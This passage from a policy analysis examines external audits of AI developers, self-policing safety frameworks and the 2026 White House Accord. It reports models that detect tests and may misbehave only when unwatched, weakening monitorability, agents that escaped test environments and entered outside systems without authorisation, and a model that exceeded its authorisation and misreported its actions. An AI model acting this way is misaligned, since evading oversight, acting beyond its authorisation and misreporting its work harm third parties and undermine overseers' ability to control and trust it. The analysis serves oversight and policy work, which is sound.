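METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort and could not take their OpenAI devices off the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses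 that affected its working safeguards, but neither group has checked the repairs. Two people found these flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that outside auditing is useful even when access is limited.

In the most extensive review so far, METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This review came closer to AAL-2 than the earlier ones because it used internal data and staff interviews and addressed a question about the whole company.

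Government testers have published more about models than about companies. On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. The test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, no longer publishes its results, so outsiders cannot judge them.

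### Who controls the published version

Developers give reviewers access under contracts that also govern what the reviewers may publish. Anthropic had the right to check METR's 2025 review for confidential information before publication, but changed nothing. In the four-company review, each participant could approve the use of its non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that no redactions were important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

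METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help rivals speed up. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public must trust METR on a finding that was partly about whether to trust Anthropic.

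At OpenAI in the summer, METR and Redwood could not reveal what the company had redacted. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. Readers of the summary cannot tell how much the redactions matter, which makes this the weakest of the arrangements.

Terms for outside auditors improved somewhat in the autumn, as developers that had signed the White House Accord prepared for the independent assessment it promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require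 narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, announced on November 16, vary more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a restriction under which Apollo can publish what staff tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

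Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the nonprofit's six-week review at OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, will list the requests that OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An independent report would be most valuable for those models, because nobody outside OpenAI can test them.

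Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a review is not independent when the company has so much say over its staff, access and scope. The criticism is largely fair, and it applies to Anthropic too, since both companies chose their evaluators. However, the right to disclose a refusal is very useful to a government, which could discourage developers from withholding evidence by treating a refused request as a breach of the mandate.

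Public testers face similar conditions when they depend on voluntary access. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI, a government body, to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI models. AISI accepted this limit but said it made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The European Commission, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access.

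### Why a good test can still mislead

Even with complete access, an auditor has to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In a November study of six models, described by Exame, OpenAI found such remarks in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions it examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs than in the previous model that the model suspects it is being tested.

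An audit could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a test in 80% of test runs and wrongly suspects one in 10% of real tasks. It misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and then 1% of the time. The auditor would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real use would be 0.9%. Running the test more often would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong number. Nobody knows how closely real models fit this pattern, and counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test misses any suspicion it does not write down.

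Monitoring a model in use is an alternative to relying on tests. Developers often have a second AI model review what an agent does and the reasoning it writes. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

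A monitor can perform worse when it has more information. In one AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps. Still, an auditor should measure a monitor's performance instead of assuming that more access improves it.

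Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. AISI described its December cyber results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A more skilful tester, or one with more time, might have found stronger abilities in the same models.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether it makes sense to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can verify a company's accounts because there are agreed rules for preparing them. Developers do not make standardised claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method of measuring it. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as "safe", but a weaker one against narrower checks. For example, METR and Redwood's search for flaws in OpenAI's monitoring produced definite results without a theory of the overall risk.

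### Conditions an auditor could verify today

A government writing a mandate would therefore find some conditions much easier to enforce than others:

| Condition of the mandate | Can an auditor verify it today? |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the required tests and reported them accurately | Yes, from the records and by repeating tests on a saved copy |
| Safeguards resist a specified set of attacks at a specified rate | Yes, for the version tested |
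| Required security controls are in place | Largely, but not that nobody has stolen anything |
| The right people approved a release and saw the evidence | Largely, with records and private interviews |
| The developer monitors its internal use of AI | Partly, since an auditor can find gaps but not show that none remain |
| The developer has repaired a known flaw | Yes, if the auditor may return |
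| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Only in part, since a test can disprove the claim but not prove it |
| The developer has disclosed everything relevant | No |
| The model will behave in use as it did under test | No |
| The risk of catastrophe is below a stated level | No |

The first four conditions concern what a developer did or how a fixed version of a model performed, while judging the last three requires trusting the developer or making a prediction. A mandate can still include the last three, but the authority would seldom have firm evidence of a breach until something went wrong.

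Careful drafting can make some untestable promises testable. For example, an auditor cannot confirm that a developer's agents never act without supervision, but can check whether the developer logged every agent session it knew about, planted some violations to see how many its monitors caught, and reported the misses within a week. These checks would require access to internal models and the right to publish the results, both of which OpenAI's agreement with Transluce restricts.

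## How developers have policed themselves since 2023

Developers have been making formal safety promises to the US government since July 2023, long enough to see how they behave when nobody can enforce the rules. That month, the Biden White House agreed eight voluntary commitments with seven companies. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft, but the White House created no way to check whether they kept these promises.

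In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had made public by the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

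These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may have guarded its weights well and had good reason not to explain how. But Wang and colleagues were generous with some points. For example, companies that make no audio or images automatically passed most of the watermarking questions. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. That fits King and Lenox's point that small groups may cooperate without sanctions. But the commitments also suited those six better, because many of the other signatories did not build frontier models.

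### Frameworks that developers can rewrite

A developer's safety framework typically names a dangerous ability, describes how the developer will test for it, and sets out the safeguards it will add if a model has that ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers followed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing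 development, which makes it hard for outsiders to prove that a company has broken a commitment.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) finds that the framework requests some evaluations but requires none, and that it allows the chief executive alone to release a model with dangerous abilities, especially if other developers have done so. xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model could be dishonest in a test called MASK. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI then released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

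The most important promise in the early frameworks was to stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to seven outside experts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this promise by July 2026. The experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and gave no company an overall grade above C+. The panel included prominent researchers who share the institute's concerns, which may have made the grades harsher, but the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment is easy to confirm.

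Anthropic dropped its commitment on February 24, 2026. It argued mainly that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

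Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, came to accept much of this. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they note that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where rivals lacked similar safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk, but it would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. That June, Amodei did call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

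Anthropic's revision was part of a wider pattern. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers' published explanations clearly identified only 36% of all material changes, and developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research. It deleted the number and told readers it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

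The 75% figure excludes new commitments. With those included, just under half of all changes loosened a framework. Claude models also did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The finding about poor explanations is more useful to a regulator, because a developer could easily fix the problem by publishing a marked-up copy of each new version. Anthropic usually does this, but did not for the February revision, its largest.

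Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. Enforced self-regulation would also require an official to approve the framework and any changes, but SB 53 does not, so a developer that expects to break a rule can rewrite it first.

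### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises on September 29, 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI, fills a single page. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Amodei for Anthropic. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four commitments, under which each company will:

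1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working as intended;
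4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now the Accord has no legal force and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But under the text each company polices itself and has no right to inspect the others. The nuclear utilities did police one another, because each would have to pay for an accident at another's plant.

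Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the Accord and circulated the draft, and Huang and administration officials helped shape it, according to reports collected in Stan's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch but did not sign, although both companies had scored well on the 2023 commitments. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

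On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

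The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when members of the Force met the six companies, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. The dates are useful, but they leave the hardest questions open:

| Commitment | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
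| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and who reads the report |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | What the controls must achieve |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | Who decides whether they are high enough |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027, as an aim | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

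The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to satisfy the second commitment with their existing evaluators.

### Why the Accord is not yet a mandate

The Accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies already had that responsibility, so the government has transferred no public power to them. The Accord lists areas of concern, such as biosecurity, but sets no maximum level of risk for a model and no end date for the arrangement. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company uses only internally.

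The promised audit is also weaker than it sounds. An auditor will assess whether the controls operate as intended, which in practice means as the company intended, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. The company will choose the auditor, who will report to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors and nobody repeated the work, the auditors missed about two-thirds of violations.

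No permission depends on the Accord, so there is nothing to revoke, and a company can leave. The closest thing to a sanction is consumer law, since the FTC can act against a company that misleads customers by breaking a public promise. That could work for a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by December 31, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

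Congress could turn the Accord into enforced self-regulation by requiring an agency to approve the minimum standards due in January and receive the auditors' reports directly, and by letting it overrule a company that ignored them. The agency would add little if it could not judge the standards.

### Escaped agents and a withheld model

The Accord's clause on hacking followed incidents at three of the companies that signed it. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face.

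OpenAI's agents had also improperly accessed websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government portal for health statistics. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on September 28 for its response to the Australian case. The company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A developer that investigates itself can decide when its victims find out, unless a law sets a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act would for critical incidents.

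On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The monitoring worked, but two and a half hours is a long time for a fast agent to remain uncontained. The suspension is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop work without being ordered to.

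On September 28, the day before the Accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

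OpenAI gave up a valuable launch because of its own test results, which is the best evidence so far that self-regulation can restrain a developer. But the agent exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did, faults that business customers would have noticed and not wanted to pay for. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that companies control harms to their customers better than harms that fall mainly on strangers, so the decision is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

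OpenAI's earlier decision to release the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also looks less cautious. OpenAI itself said the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations significantly more often than two older OpenAI models.

The agents escaped during testing and training, so withholding a release would not have prevented the incidents. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. A mandate limited to release decisions would not cover the stages when the known escapes happened.

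### Intervention without a mandate

Americans appear to want firmer rules than the Accord provides. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A Marist poll before the 2026 midterms found that 65% of registered voters opposed building data centres in their area. Neither question measured trust in developers directly, and opposition to data centres may reflect concern about electricity bills more than safety. But the Gallup result suggests that most people would not accept faster innovation as a reason to leave the companies unregulated.

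The federal government has not left them entirely alone, but it has intervened case by case, mostly without published rules:

| Intervention | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, from June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary for developers | Continues under secret terms |
| Order of June 12, 2026 against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls | Anthropic switched both models off for 19 days |
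| Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Two separate laws | One court ruled against the government in August, another for it in September |

The testing framework began as a compromise. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30. A group led by the National Security Agency was to write the detailed terms by early August, but De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the White House then decided to keep them secret. It has not published which models the framework covers, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out or how a developer can appeal. The government has also not published the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to restricted models.

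Developers cooperate although the order does not compel them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says people at leading AI companies told reporters in May that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Their wish to avoid such steps gives officials influence, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials use it well. De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to be secret and proposes publishing everything else. Export controls on encryption are a precedent, since the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified.

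The June order against Anthropic shows what can happen when cooperation breaks down. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on the two models got no warning of the shutdown. Officials had published no criteria for the decision and defined no process for restoring the models. If the order began on June 12, a 19-day shutdown would have ended around July 1. Officials had acted quickly against what they saw as a danger, which an overseer must be able to do. But developers cannot learn from a sanction what conduct to avoid unless the grounds for it are published.

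In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally for suppliers that might compromise defence systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

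The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning complicates the case for delegation, because a developer's control over its models is also the main reason to let it test them. If officials can punish a developer for refusing military uses, a company that holds a testing mandate may also fear losing it for reasons unrelated to testing. Published grounds and a right of appeal would protect an honest mandate holder, but all three interventions lack them, except where Anthropic has obtained a hearing by going to court.

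### Rivals setting a common limit

Developers could make promises jointly if competition makes individual ones hard to keep. Rai reports that Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower AI development. On November 30, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

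OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word of a text, and the text has N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 would lower the perplexity to 2. Because a lower score means better prediction, developers would agree on a floor, and none would go below it without showing its safeguards. An auditor with a saved copy of a model and an agreed text could recalculate the score exactly.

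Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it a much better hacker or researcher without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Two models with a perplexity of 3 might therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a developer at the floor would have a strong incentive to keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

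Two close rivals exchanged proposals and figures within a week, which is encouraging. But their disagreement illustrates why rivals make poor rule-makers. Each benefits from a measure that binds its competitors first, and a developer that has fallen behind gains from any limit that stops the leader. Rivals also cannot bind a company that stays out of their agreement. A public body would need the developers' data to choose a good measure, but it would have no model of its own to protect.

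An agreement among developers to slow down may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to sell a better product looks like one. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warns that the Accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Calling publicly for a slower pace, or asking Congress to impose one, is generally lawful, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies actually agreed to restrain competition.

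Safety is a limited defence when agreements between developers are challenged under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and a profession could not decide for itself that competition was unsafe. Rules that set a minimum level of security would probably be easier to defend than a cap on what models can do, because companies could still compete on everything above the minimum.

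Trump's signature on the Accord would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme did not make oil companies immune from antitrust law. The FTC's chairman could decline to bring a case, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives competitors a legal defence for carrying out a voluntary agreement for national defence if the government sponsors the agreement and supervises their meetings.
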